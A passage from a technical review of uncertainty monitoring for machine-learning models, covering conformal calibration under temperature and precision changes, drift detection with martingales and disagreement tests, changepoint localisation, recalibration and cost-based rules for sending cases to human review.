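A change of settings can make the scores systematically higher or lower, which invalidates the rank argument behind the conformal guarantee. Doula and Mühlhäuser give an extreme example in which every calibration score is 0 and every new score is 1, so the threshold is 0 and coverage is zero.

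To see how temperature does this in a less extreme case, suppose a model gives three options logits of 2, 1 and 0, and the second option is right. The probabilities are 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19 at a temperature of 2, and 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 at 0.5. The score in the main experiments is one minus the probability, so the right answer's score rises from 0.69 to 0.88. If calibration at the higher temperature set a threshold of 0.75, the prediction set would include the right answer at a temperature of 2 but not at 0.5, even though the logits are the same.

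MMLU-Pro was especially vulnerable because these small models often ranked the right answer far down, and a lower temperature takes probability away from low-ranked options. The sets shrank from an average of 7.1 options with matched calibration to 4.0 with mismatched calibration, and to 2.6 in the worst case. Someone who looked only at set size would have concluded that the models had become more certain.

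Mismatched calibration could also raise coverage above the target. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on DBpedia-14, coverage was 90.8% with matched calibration but averaged 94.6% with mismatched. Doula and Mühlhäuser have no theory that predicts the direction of the error, but this result is consistent with how temperature changes the scores. The model's first choice was nearly always right, and a lower temperature makes the first choice more probable. If the first option in the example had been right, its score would have fallen from 0.49 to 0.13. A threshold set at a higher temperature would then be looser than necessary, and the sets would contain the right answer more often than the target.

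The opposite mismatch, calibrating at a low temperature and deploying at a higher one, should be dangerous for an accurate model, because few answers at the higher temperature can meet the very strict threshold set at the lower one. Doula and Mühlhäuser's results for the same Qwen model are consistent with this. They kept the model at 4-bit precision and averaged the results over all four deployment temperatures. Coverage with mismatched settings was 56.7% on average and 22.0% with the worst calibration settings. The sets in that worst case contained only 0.22 labels on average, so most were empty.

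The audit doesn't isolate the effect of precision, although Doula and Mühlhäuser conclude that a change in either precision or temperature is enough to cause a mismatch. Both of the averages they report include calibration at other temperatures. Averaged over the three deployment precisions at a temperature of 0.5, mismatched coverage on MMLU-Pro was 64.8%, almost the same as before. Averaged over the deployment temperatures at 4-bit precision, it was 84.2%. The low deployment temperature seems to account for much of the damage on MMLU-Pro.

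### The cost of more conservative thresholds

If the operator knows the deployment settings, matched calibration solves the problem. The engineer reruns the calibration questions with the new settings and computes a new threshold, and the old labels remain valid. Calibration is harder when the settings vary or the person responsible for the monitor doesn't know them.

Pooling calibration data from all 12 combinations of settings guarantees average coverage over that same mixture. Coverage can be much lower for a model that always runs with one combination, and it was only 68.6% on MMLU-Pro in the main experiment.

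Doula and Mühlhäuser tested two more cautious methods. The max-threshold method computes a separate threshold for each combination and always uses the largest. A larger threshold can only add labels to a set, so coverage is at least 90% for every combination on the list.

The latent-robust method tries to work out which settings are in use. It first computes a threshold for each setting, with a 5% error target. For each new question, it counts how many labels each threshold would admit, and a small classifier uses these counts to find the settings that could plausibly have produced the scores. The method then uses the largest threshold among the plausible settings. This second step also has a 5% error target, so the two steps together allow at most 10% error. The guarantee holds on average over the settings, not for each one separately as the max-threshold guarantee does.

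On MMLU-Pro, sets that were already large became larger. The table shows the average number of options per set across the eight models, all at 4-bit precision.

| Deployment | Matched | Max-threshold | Latent-robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.5 | 7.1 | 7.5 | 8.6 |
| Average over four temperatures | 7.1 | 8.9 | 9.2 |

In the main experiment, the max-threshold method enlarged the sets only slightly because the low temperature already required nearly the largest threshold. Across all the temperatures, it returned almost every option and covered about 98% of the right answers. The latent-robust sets were larger in both rows, mainly because a 5% error target requires higher thresholds than a 10% one. The increase in set size also varied by model. On DBpedia-14 in the main experiment, Gemma 2's sets grew from 3.5 labels with matched calibration to 6.0 with the max-threshold method and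 10.8 with the latent-robust one, out of 14.

These figures come from small models that choose among fixed labels. Results may differ for free text, because temperature then also affects which answers the model samples. But the same general pattern appeared with two other nonconformity scores and several error targets, so the problem isn't specific to one conformal setup.

### Average coverage and severe disease

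In medicine, a monitor often has to work at hospitals that supplied none of its calibration data. *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification* reports a test of this kind for pancreatic tumours. Four conformal procedures were set to include the right subtype in 95% of cases, but they did so for only 78–85% of patients from another cohort. There were only two subtypes, so a set containing both would always have been right, but the thresholds left a single label in nearly every set.

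Reweighting for new inputs left coverage unchanged at 84.7%, possibly because the relation between the tumour measurements and the subtypes also differed between cohorts. With an 80% target, all four procedures reached at least 81% coverage, so a hospital that had checked only that target would have found nothing wrong.

Average coverage can also hide which patients the monitor fails. *Uncertainty-Aware AI-Assisted Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Fundus Images with Ordinal Conformal Prediction* examined classifiers that grade diabetic damage to the retina from photographs. The researchers trained and calibrated them on one collection, where coverage on held-out photographs was close to the target. Coverage was too low on two outside collections. On one of them, IDRiD, the failures were concentrated in patients with severe disease, so the overall figure understated the risk for the patients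 who most needed a correct grade.

The researchers then required every prediction set to consist of adjacent grades, because the grades describe successive stages of one disease. This improved coverage for severe cases, but it also made the sets larger, which tends to raise coverage by itself. The method still needed calibration and testing on outside data. A hospital that adopts such a system would need enough labelled severe cases from its own patients to measure coverage for them separately, and those cases may be scarce.

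## How can a monitor detect drift and recalibrate?

The simplest way to detect drift is to track a monitor's average uncertainty, which requires no labels, and investigate when it rises. An engineer records the usual level on held-out cases and compares each new batch with it. Suppose the entropy of a classifier's predictions averages 0.30 bits on the held-out cases, with a standard deviation of 0.40. The average over a batch of 100 cases then has a standard error of 0.04, so without drift a batch would seldom average more than 0.38. Disagreement among ensemble members can be tracked the same way.

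This alarm works only if drift makes the model less certain, which it doesn't always do. In the earlier example of a new lung disease that looks like pneumonia, the hospital's classifier would stay just as confident while making more mistakes.

Average confidence may hardly change even when the inputs do. Shao, Yang and Ren (2020), in *Increasing Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks via Accuracy Monitoring*, tested a network that recognises traffic signs. On slightly rotated and shifted pictures, the network was right 84.0% of the time and its average confidence was 93.9%. In another test set, half the pictures had small adversarial changes designed to make the network misclassify them. Accuracy on that set was only 42.9%, but average confidence was still 91.8%.

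### A change in inputs is not a loss of accuracy

A drift alarm can also go off when nothing is wrong. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) warns that data can shift without the model deteriorating, so alarms based on the data alone can lead to unnecessary retraining. It describes an uncertainty-based monitor for regression models that detected deterioration better than earlier methods.

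*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. If more young adults arrive at the hospital, the inputs change, but the predictions may improve because young adults' risk is lower and easier to predict. If the patients are much older than those in the training data, the predictions may get worse. They may also get worse if a new microbe is especially dangerous to children, even if the mix of patients stays the same.

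Without labels, nobody can detect the new microbe's effect from the model's inputs and outputs. If two hospitals have identical patient records but only one has the microbe, any statistic computed from the records and predictions is the same at both, even though the model is less accurate where the microbe is present. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022) state in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* that covariate shift, a new mix of inputs, is the only kind of shift that unlabelled data can identify.

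An engineer can infer more by making assumptions. Suppose a model is right for 95% of younger patients and 70% of elderly ones, and the share of elderly patients rises from 20% to 50%. If accuracy within each group stays the same, overall accuracy falls from 90% to 82.5%.

A monitor can also recover the new label frequencies if the inputs for each label look the same as before. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of pneumonia cases and 10% of other cases, and now flags 18% of all X-rays. If q is the share of patients with pneumonia, then 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.18, so q is 10%. But unlabelled data cannot confirm the assumption behind either calculation.

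### Estimating accuracy from a few labels

Shao and colleagues relied less on such assumptions by collecting a small number of labels. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Run the primary model on a labelled public dataset, and record its softmax probabilities and whether each answer is right.
2. Train 20 small networks to predict from the probabilities alone whether an answer is right.
3. Apply these networks to the user's data, and have people label the 1% of cases on which the networks are most uncertain.
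4. Retrain the last layers of the small networks on the new labels.
5. Count the share of the remaining answers that each network judges to be right, and average the 20 results.

They tested this on an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. The small networks started with 9,000 pictures from CINIC-10, another collection with ten classes.

| Test pictures | True accuracy | Average confidence | Estimated accuracy |
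|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.6% | 97.6% | 93.1% |
| CINIC-10 | 76.2% | 94.4% | 76.9% |
| STL-10 | 63.0% | 93.2% | 63.4% |
| Adversarial | 37.8% | 78.8% | 38.7% |

The small networks separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as the classifier's highest softmax probability did. They estimated the total better, probably because the new labels corrected their overall level of confidence. When Shao and colleagues instead labelled a random 1% of the adversarial pictures, the estimates were less reliable, ranging from 28% to 51% over 100 attempts.

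However, the procedure collects labels only where the small networks are uncertain. If drift causes errors with confident, ordinary-looking probabilities, few of them will get labels and the networks may classify them as correct. Random sampling avoids this problem, but it takes about 400 labels to measure an accuracy near 80% with a standard error of 2 points.

### Searching for a model that disagrees

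Members of an ordinary ensemble may disagree about unfamiliar inputs, but they aren't trained to. Ginsberg and colleagues designed a test called Detectron that trains new classifiers, of the same type as the primary model, to label the training data correctly while contradicting the primary model on a batch of new inputs.

The house-price example shows why this can work. Its training data contained no sea views, so a new model could weight sea views differently without changing its estimates for the training houses. Its estimate for any house with a view could therefore differ from the primary model's. For another ordinary detached house, it could not give a different estimate without also getting the training prices wrong.

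The training loss for the new classifiers is proportional to

Σ (loss on training examples) + λ Σ (disagreement loss on new inputs)

The disagreement loss is lowest when a classifier spreads its probability evenly over every class except the primary model's answer. Ginsberg and colleagues set λ, the weight on this loss, to 1/(m + 1), where m is the number of new inputs. With ten new inputs, λ is 1/11. If each correct training label counts for one point, disagreeing on all ten new inputs counts for only 10/11 of a point, so matching the training labels takes priority. Each additional classifier concentrates on the new inputs on which every earlier one agreed with the primary model.

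In the cleanest version of the test, the engineer trains the classifiers on some of the new inputs and measures disagreement on the rest. Suppose the classifiers disagree with the primary model on 8 of 10 held-out new inputs but only 3 of 10 held-out familiar ones. By an exact test, a difference at least this large in that direction would occur 3.5% of the time if both sets came from the same source. But splitting a small batch wastes data, so Detectron trains and measures on all the new inputs, then repeats the procedure with familiar inputs for comparison.

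Ginsberg and colleagues report that Detectron outperformed earlier tests on images and tabular data, particularly with as few as ten new inputs. They say an established test based on softmax outputs needed about 200. *Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold* (2025) later chose Detectron because it needs little tuning and performs best with fewer than 100 samples.

A high disagreement rate indicates that the training data don't determine the answers to the new inputs, but the primary model may still have answered them correctly. The test also requires the original training data and a new round of training for every batch, which can be impractical when the model is large or the training data are confidential medical records.

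*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) avoids the retraining by using a Bayesian head. Its method, D3M, gives the primary model the variational last layer that Harrison and colleagues developed. For each batch, D3M draws many sets of predictions from the head, measures how often each set differs from the model's usual answers, and keeps the highest rate. Before deployment, it does this for many random batches of familiar cases and records the rates. In deployment, it raises an alarm if a new batch's rate is higher than, say, 95% of the recorded ones.

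This needs only ordinary passes through the model. But predictions drawn from a last layer mostly agree, so D3M makes them more varied by also choosing each label at random according to its probability. Ambiguous inputs can therefore raise the disagreement rate too. Like other last-layer methods, D3M is vulnerable to feature collapse.

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on heart-disease records from several hospitals, a newer test set for CIFAR-10, microscope slides of tissue, and hospital records for predicting death within 14 days. They report that it raised few false alarms under harmless shifts and was competitive at detecting harmful ones. Their proofs require assumptions about how the inputs shift and how the true labels behave.

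The 5% false-alarm rate applies to each batch. If an operator runs an independent check every day and there is no drift, false alarms will occur about once every 20 days. The probability of at least one false alarm in 100 days is 99.4%.

### Betting against exchangeability

A conformal test martingale can run continuously while limiting the chance that it ever raises a false alarm. A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value, like a gambler's money in a fair game. Here the gambler bets that the data are not exchangeable.

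Each bet is on a conformal p-value, the share of nonconformity scores, including the new case's own, that are at least as high as the new case's score. If one of 19 calibration scores is higher than the new score and the rest are lower, the p-value is 2/20, or 0.1. Without drift, the new score is equally likely to have any rank. A random rule for counting ties, including the new score's tie with itself, makes the p-value exactly uniform between 0 and 1. If drift makes the model's errors larger, low p-values become more common. The nonconformity score normally depends on the true answer, so the operator needs labels for the new cases.

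Suppose the gambler starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by 2(1 − p) after each case. P-values below 0.5 increase the stake and those above 0.5 reduce it. If p is uniform, the multiplier averages 1, so the game is fair.

| Case | p-value | Multiplier | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 1.8 | 1.80 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 1.9 | 3.42 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 1.8 | 6.16 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 1.6 | 9.85 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 1.9 | 18.71 |
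| 6 | 0.10 | 1.8 | 33.69 |

Together, these p-values raise the stake to about 33.7, although none is extraordinary on its own. With a threshold of 20, the alarm goes off at the sixth case.

Without drift, the chance that the stake will ever reach 20 is at most 5%. No stopping rule can make a fair game profitable, so if the gambler stops as soon as the stake reaches 20, the expected final stake is still at most 1. If the probability of reaching 20 is q, those outcomes contribute at least 20q to the expected stake, so 20q ≤ 1 and q is at most 5%. In general, the probability of ever reaching c is at most 1/c. This is Ville's inequality. The operator can check after every case without increasing this probability.

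The argument holds only if each bet is fair regardless of the earlier p-values. The standard method ensures this by adding each case to the calibration set after the gambler has bet on it.

A long period without drift makes later drift slower to detect. Although the multiplier averages 1, a few large wins account for much of that average, and the typical stake shrinks by about 26% per case. After 100 ordinary cases, it is usually less than a trillionth of its starting value. If every p-value then becomes 0.1, a typical stake needs 58 cases to reach 20, compared with six for a new gambler.

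Cautious betting reduces the losses. Prinster and colleagues multiply the stake by 1 + ε(p − 0.5), where ε can be −1, 0 or 1, and move money between these bets according to past results. An ε of 0 leaves the stake unchanged, and an ε of 1 makes money when p-values are unusually high.

Another remedy is the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, which adds a new gambler with a stake of 1 at every case and raises an alarm when the gamblers' combined money reaches c. Without drift, the expected total grows by 1 per case, so the average wait for a false alarm is at least c cases. This guarantee is weaker, because false alarms will keep occurring if the monitor runs long enough, but the procedure reacts faster to drift.

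### Ignoring drift that reweighting can correct

An ordinary conformal martingale tests for any departure from exchangeability, so it can raise an alarm over harmless drift. To avoid this, Prinster and colleagues' WATCH system uses weighted p-values, in which each calibration case counts in proportion to how much more common its inputs have become.

Suppose the share of elderly patients rises from 20% to 50%. Each elderly patient then gets a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and each younger one a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. The calibration set contains 4 elderly and 15 younger patients. Three of the elderly patients, and none of the younger ones, have higher scores than a new elderly patient. Her ordinary p-value is 4/20 = 0.20, which would multiply the gambler's stake by 1.6. Her weighted p-value is 10/21.9 = 0.46, which would multiply it by only 1.09, because scores as high as hers are more common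 in the new mix of patients than in the old one.

WATCH starts with equal weights. A separate martingale monitors only the inputs, and when it passes a threshold, WATCH starts estimating the weights with a classifier that separates old inputs from new ones. The combination of alarms helps diagnose the cause. If only the main martingale raises an alarm, the relation between inputs and labels has probably changed. If both do, WATCH attributes the problem to inputs too unusual for reweighting to correct. It would probably give the same diagnosis if a new scanner changed both the inputs and their relation to the labels.

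In a test on a survey of medical spending, the mix of people changed after the 500th of 3,000 cases. The ordinary conformal intervals became more likely to contain the true value, but the ordinary martingale still raised an alarm. WATCH made the intervals narrower, kept coverage at its 90% target and raised no alarm. On CIFAR-10, WATCH raised no alarm for mild and moderate changes in brightness, but it did when 70% of the pictures had the most severe change.

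Prinster and colleagues also changed the relation between inputs and labels, and counted how many cases passed before each method detected the change. They compared WATCH with methods from a 2021 paper by Podkopaev and Ramdas, which monitor how often prediction sets miss the true label. The table gives average delays over 200 runs for weighted prediction sets. Where the false-alarm limit is 1%, it applies to the whole monitoring period, however long.

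| Method | False-alarm limit | Medical spending | Bicycle hire | Superconductors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WATCH martingale | 1% chance of ever | 116 | 190 | 173 |
| Sequential test on misses | 1% chance of ever | 537 | 603 | 803 |
| WATCH with Shiryaev–Roberts | 20,000 cases on average | 102 | 156 | 143 |
| Change detector on misses | 20,000 cases on average | 111 | 154 | 193 |

With the stricter limit, WATCH detected changes more than three times as fast as the Podkopaev and Ramdas methods, probably in part because a p-value reflects the size of each error rather than only whether there was a miss. The Podkopaev and Ramdas methods also need an additional held-out dataset. WATCH's advantage was smaller with the looser limit, and nearly disappeared on bicycle hire. A hospital that confirms ten diagnoses a day would take 10 to 19 days to detect a change at WATCH's speeds.

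WATCH's false-alarm bound is approximate in practice. It assumes that the weights are exact, but a classifier has to estimate them. To save computation, WATCH also stops adding cases to the calibration set once it starts reweighting, so the later p-values depend on the same calibration scores and are not strictly independent.

The original theorem also lacked a necessary condition, that a new case may depend on which cases came before it but not on their order. Prinster and colleagues added this in a later version, after a review with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 showed that it was missing. They say the test they ran satisfies the condition.

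If true labels never arrive, a system has to estimate them, as in a 2024 method by Amoukou and colleagues that Prinster and colleagues cite. The false-alarm guarantee holds for actual errors only as far as the estimates are reliable.

### Finding when the change happened

After an alarm, an engineer needs to know which recent cases came after the change, because only those are suitable for a new calibration set. *Conformal changepoint localization* (Hore and Ramdas, 2026) introduces CONCH, a method that returns a set of possible change times that contains the true time with a chosen probability. CONCH works on a finished record, so it has no detection delay or false-alarm rate. Its main version assumes that exactly one change occurred and that the cases on each side of it are exchangeable.

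For each candidate time, CONCH separately shuffles the cases before and after it. If the candidate is right, the shuffled sequences are as likely as the original one. Suppose the true change came after case 15 and the candidate is after case 20. Shuffling the first 20 cases mixes the five from after the change with the 15 from before it, which makes the change after case 15 harder to detect. Case 20 then looks more plausible in most of the shuffled sequences than in the original. CONCH calculates a p-value from this comparison and rejects the candidate if the p-value is too low.

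Any plausibility score gives valid coverage, but a good one produces smaller sets. Hore and Ramdas built scores from classifiers that could separate the cases before the change from those after it. In a sequence of 800 pictures that switched from photographs to sketches after number 350, the 95% set contained only 350 and 351. In a sequence of 1,000 film reviews that switched from positive to negative after number 400, the 95% set contained 400 and 401.

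Smaller changes are harder to locate. When the share of positive reviews fell only from 60% to 40%, the set of plausible change points ran from review 326 to review 463. To be reasonably sure of using only reviews from after the change, an engineer would have to start the new calibration set after review 463 and discard 63 reviews that also came after the change.

Corrupted data can make the sets of candidate change times too large to be useful, though their coverage remains valid if the corruption affects cases at random. *Conformal Changepoint Localization and Root Cause Analysis with Corrupted Observations* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a classifier's uncertainty to reduce the influence of cases that are probably corrupted. The researchers blurred pictures or added noise to the data, and measured the average number of candidate times in the 95% set. One of the datasets records daily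 phone activity in Milan, with a change at the start of the Christmas holiday.

| Data | Possible times | CONCH, no corruption | CONCH, 70% corrupted | Uncertain cases excluded | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs to sketches | 799 | 2.1 | 137.4 | 18.8 | 3.6 |
| Worms to snails | 399 | 1.0 | 345.3 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Phone activity | 62 | 4.2 | 56.4 | 36.5 | 30.1 |

The last two columns also refer to data with 70% corruption, and both methods used that percentage. A version that learned its weights without that figure gave average set sizes of 6.8, 5.6 and 36.9. Yu and colleagues found that Monte Carlo dropout was a less effective source of uncertainty than evidential learning, in which a network outputs a Dirichlet distribution. The weighting method works best when corruption makes the classifier uncertain, as artificial blur and noise often do. Corrupted cases that the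 classifier is still confident about would keep their influence.

### Recalibrating with weights

If the engineer has enough labels from after the change, the usual solution is to repeat the split conformal procedure on those cases. Weighted conformal prediction can reuse the old labels instead, but it needs an estimate of how the inputs changed.

If a classifier trained to tell old inputs from new ones gives an input a probability π of being new, the weight is

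w(x) = π / (1 − π) × (number of old inputs / number of new inputs)

With equal numbers of old and new inputs, if the classifier gives an input a probability π of 0.8 of being new, that input gets a weight of 4. The classifier's calibration matters because a π of 0.9 would raise the weight to 9.

For the hospital with more elderly patients, the weights of 2.5 and 0.625 would reduce the effective size of a calibration set of 100 patients to 64.

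### Adjusting the error level after each case

Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed in 2021, doesn't need to know what changed. It makes the prediction sets larger after a miss and slightly smaller after a success:

α_next = α_now + γ(target − error)

Here α is the error level used to set the conformal threshold, error is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, and γ controls the size of the adjustment. With a target error rate of 0.1 and γ = 0.05, one miss lowers α from 0.1 to 0.1 + 0.05 × (0.1 − 1) = 0.055. With 99 calibration scores, the threshold moves from the 90th smallest score to the 95th. Each success raises α by 0.005, so nine successes reverse the effect of one miss.

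Adding up the updates over T cases gives

average error − target = (α_start − α_end) / (γT)

The level α cannot fall below −0.045, because at 0 or lower the set contains every possible answer and cannot miss. So the number of misses can exceed 10% of the cases by at most (0.1 + 0.045)/0.05 = 2.9, however the data drift. A similar limit prevents the sets from staying too large indefinitely, so the miss rate approaches 10%.

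The guarantee doesn't make individual prediction sets useful. Three misses in a row lower α from 0.1 to −0.035, and the method then returns every possible answer for at least the next eight cases. A smaller γ avoids such abrupt changes but adapts more slowly. With γ = 0.005, misses could exceed the number expected at the target rate by as many as 20.9.

For free text, the limit can fail altogether, because lowering α cannot prevent a miss when none of the sampled answers is right.

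The method also needs timely labels, since each update depends on whether the last prediction set contained the true outcome. If a model predicts death within 14 days, the label for a patient who survives may not be available for two weeks. Until then, the system keeps using a level based on older cases.

Even with immediate labels, adaptive conformal inference controls only the long-run average error rate. If one patient in ten has severe disease, it could be wrong on every severe case and still meet the 10% error target.

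## When should a system act on a monitor's warning?

A system should act on a warning when acting costs less, on average, than trusting the answer. Suppose a wrong answer costs $10, a right one costs nothing, and review by a person who is always right costs $1. If the answer has probability p of being wrong, giving it costs $10p on average, which is less than $1 only when p is below 0.1. The system should therefore answer when the monitor's confidence that the answer is right is above 0.9, and send other cases to review. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) traces the optimal rule for rejecting cases to work C. K. Chow published in 1970.

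The system should send a case to review when p, the probability that its answer is wrong, exceeds the cost of review divided by the cost of an error. This threshold rises if reviewers make mistakes. If review costs 1, an error costs 10 and reviewers are wrong 10% of the time, each review costs 1 + 10 × 0.1 = 2 on average, so the system should answer whenever p is below 0.2.

Some errors are also worse than others. Suppose the penalty is 50 for missing a case of pneumonia, 5 for wrongly diagnosing one, and 1 for sending a case to a reviewer. If reviewers are always right, the system should answer "no pneumonia" only when the probability of pneumonia is below 2%, and "pneumonia" only when it is above 80%, so it needs a different confidence threshold for each answer.

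The rule calculates expected costs from the monitor's stated probability, so it needs a calibrated monitor. If the monitor gives a group of answers a confidence of 0.92, each seems to have an expected cost of 0.8. That is less than the cost of review, so the system gives the answers without review. But if only 80% are right, the real expected cost is 2 per answer, and the system should have sent them all to review. Underconfidence wastes money too. If answers with a stated confidence of 0.85 are right 95% of the time, the system pays 1 to review each answer when giving it would have had an expected cost of 0.5.

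### The risk-coverage curve

An engineer with enough labelled examples can choose a threshold without relying on the stated probabilities. The engineer ranks the examples by confidence and measures the error rate among those above a cut-off, as if the system answered only those. Repeating this for every possible cut-off gives the risk-coverage curve, where risk is the error rate among answered cases and coverage is the share of cases answered. In conformal prediction, coverage instead means the share of prediction sets that contain the truth.

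One monitor in the first section gave confidence 0.9 to 50 answers, of which 40 were right, and 0.6 to another 50, of which 30 were right. Its risk is 20% at 50% coverage and 30% at 100% coverage. If an error carries a loss of 10 and a review a loss of 1, the average loss per case is 3 when the system answers everything, 1.5 when it answers the confident half and sends the rest to review, and 1 when it sends everything to review. With these losses, the system should send every case to review, even though the monitor partly separates good answers from bad ones.

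The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) averages the risk over all levels of coverage, and lower is better. It is about 0.23 for this monitor and 0.30 for one that gives every answer the same confidence. On the same answers, a monitor that ranked every right answer above every wrong one would score 0.05. But a primary model that is right 95% of the time also scores 0.05 with a monitor that can't rank answers. AURC therefore depends on the primary model's accuracy as well as the monitor's ranking, while AUROC measures only the ranking.

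### Scoring a model and its monitor together

In *Fail-Safe Execution of Deep Learning based Systems through Uncertainty Monitoring*, Weiss and Tonella (2021) argued for evaluating the model and its monitor together. Their monitor rejects an input when uncertainty is too high, and the system switches to a safe fallback, such as stopping a self-driving car at the side of the road. The system doesn't use the primary model's answers to rejected inputs, so it makes no sense to count them in the model's accuracy.

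They did not choose thresholds by balancing missed errors against false alarms, because nobody has a representative sample of the unexpected inputs a system will meet. They limited only the false alarms, choosing a threshold that rejected about 1%, 5% or 10% of the right answers on ordinary validation data. They then combined accuracy on the answered inputs with the share of inputs answered, using the harmonic mean:

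S = 2 / (1/accuracy + 1/share answered)

Weiss and Tonella tested softmax scores and Monte Carlo dropout on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10, traffic signs and ImageNet. They tested ensembles on all of these except ImageNet, because they used pretrained networks there. The table shows how a softmax monitor performed on corrupted digits. The last column applies the costs of 10 for an error and 1 for a review, and the first row is calculated from the network's accuracy without a monitor.

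| False-alarm setting | Share answered | Accuracy on those | S-score | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 100% | 74% | 0.85 | 2.60 |
| 1% | 82% | 84% | 0.83 | 1.49 |
| 10% | 48% | 96% | 0.64 | 0.71 |

The S-score is highest with no monitor, even though the strictest monitor gives the lowest cost. The score gives equal weight to answering more inputs and to answering them correctly, so it is a poor fit when an error costs ten times as much as a review. Weiss and Tonella also give a version with an adjustable weight, but an organisation that knows its costs can compare those costs directly.

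The false-alarm limit also failed to hold on the corrupted digits. The 10% setting rejected about 38% of the network's correct answers, based on the figures in the table. Conformal thresholds have the same problem when conditions change.

No monitor was best on every dataset and at every threshold. Ensembles had the best average ranks among the networks that Weiss and Tonella trained themselves, and the softmax monitors, which need only one pass, ranked slightly better than Monte Carlo dropout. About 20 networks or dropout passes were enough for most measures of uncertainty. Accuracy on the answered inputs was at least as high with every monitor as without one, so Weiss and Tonella conclude that any monitor is better than none. Their conclusion holds for accuracy, but a monitor with many false alarms can still do more harm than good.

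### Learning when to reject

A fixed threshold on one score is simple, but a system can also learn from its past mistakes which cases to reject. *DEGRE* (Nguyen Hong, Bach and colleagues, 2026) does this for ensembles that classify medical images. For each image, a small network called the gate receives the highest probability in the ensemble's average prediction and the entropy of that prediction. The gate trains on held-out images to predict whether the ensemble's answer is wrong, and the system rejects an image when the predicted probability of error is too high.

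Researchers tested DEGRE on twelve datasets of X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans, using ensembles of three and five networks. The standard baseline rejected images when the ensemble's confidence was low after temperature scaling. Other baselines used the variance of Monte Carlo dropout, more flexible calibration methods, the model's behaviour during training, and two detectors of unfamiliar inputs called ODIN and the energy score. DEGRE's average AURC was 68.2% lower than the standard baseline's. The table gives results for five-network ensembles on four of the datasets.

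| Images | AURC, standard | AURC, DEGRE | Rejected, standard | Rejected, DEGRE | Accuracy on the rest, standard | Accuracy on the rest, DEGRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-QU-Ex (X-ray) | 0.0009 | 0.0008 | 9.5% | 4.3% | 99.74% | 99.75% |
| SARS-CoV-2 (CT) | 0.0058 | 0.0020 | 7.8% | 4.3% | 98.84% | 98.88% |
| Intracranial haemorrhage (CT) | 0.0221 | 0.0043 | 4.6% | 7.4% | 94.82% | 95.37% |
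| Head CT haemorrhage | 0.0334 | 0.0089 | 16.7% | 6.7% | 92.00% | 92.86% |

On the COVID-QU-Ex X-rays, doctors would have to review 18 images instead of 40, with almost the same accuracy on the rest. The most striking improvement was on Head CT, but the percentages there fit a test set of only 30 scans, of which DEGRE rejected two and the standard method five. Each method then made two mistakes on the scans it accepted.

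It is also unclear why the gate helps so much. The entropy measures total uncertainty, which can be high even when the networks agree, although Nguyen Hong and colleagues describe it as a measure of disagreement. With only two classes, the highest probability determines the entropy, so adding the entropy gives the gate no new information. The gate could then improve the ranking only by learning that some more confident answers are wrong more often than less confident ones. In their ablation, adding disagreement through a fixed formula improved AURC on Head CT from 0.0334 to 0.0282 but worsened it on SARS-CoV-2 from 0.0058 to 0.0081.

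The paper also reports that DEGRE needs fewer networks. On intracranial haemorrhage, DEGRE reached an AURC of 0.0031 with three networks, seven times better than the standard method's 0.0221 with five. But the standard method scored 0.0087 with three, so much of the gap is due to its getting worse with five.

DEGRE sets its final threshold from targets instead of costs. In the experiments, the targets were 99% accuracy on accepted images and a 5% rejection rate. The threshold minimised a weighted sum of the shortfall in accuracy, the distance from the rejection target and the calibration error. A hospital can choose its own targets, but the system may miss them, as it did on intracranial haemorrhage, where accuracy was 95.37%. The sum also penalises rejecting too few images, even when accuracy is high enough. The gate depends on a validation set that resembles later cases, and it has few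 mistakes to learn from when the ensemble is right 99% of the time.

### Judging a warning by what follows it

A monitor that is often wrong can still be useful if false alarms do little harm. Shakarian cites a 2025 system for mathematics problems, by Yang and colleagues, whose error warnings had a precision of only 0.488. More than half of the flagged outputs were not errors, yet the whole system had an accuracy of 0.877. A warning prompted a more powerful language model to correct the output, so the main effect of a false alarm was an unnecessary call to that model.

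Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 700 are right, and a monitor flags 410, of which 200 are wrong. The monitor's precision is 0.488. If the system sends the flagged questions to a stronger model that answers 90% of them correctly, overall accuracy rises from 70% to 85.9%. If it responds to the same warnings with a repair that fixes half of the flagged wrong answers but spoils half of the flagged right ones, accuracy falls to 69.5%. If each warning stopped a car, 210 of the 410 stops would be unnecessary.

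Even a very accurate warning may not improve the result. Shakarian points to a theorem, published with two co-authors in 2025, about systems that respond to an error by choosing a different label. If there are ten possible labels, ruling one out still leaves nine. Shakarian's mathematics example shows that a system can get good results with low-precision warnings, but not how much the warnings contributed, because Shakarian doesn't give the system's accuracy without them.

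### Choosing which model to trust

A system can also respond to low confidence by using a different model's answer. Raw confidence is a poor basis for this choice because one model may report higher confidence than another without being more accurate. *Metacognitive Sensitivity for Test-Time Dynamic Model Selection* (Trinh, Pham et al., 2025) therefore also measures how well each model's confidence has recently distinguished its correct answers from its wrong ones, using a statistic from psychology called meta-d′.

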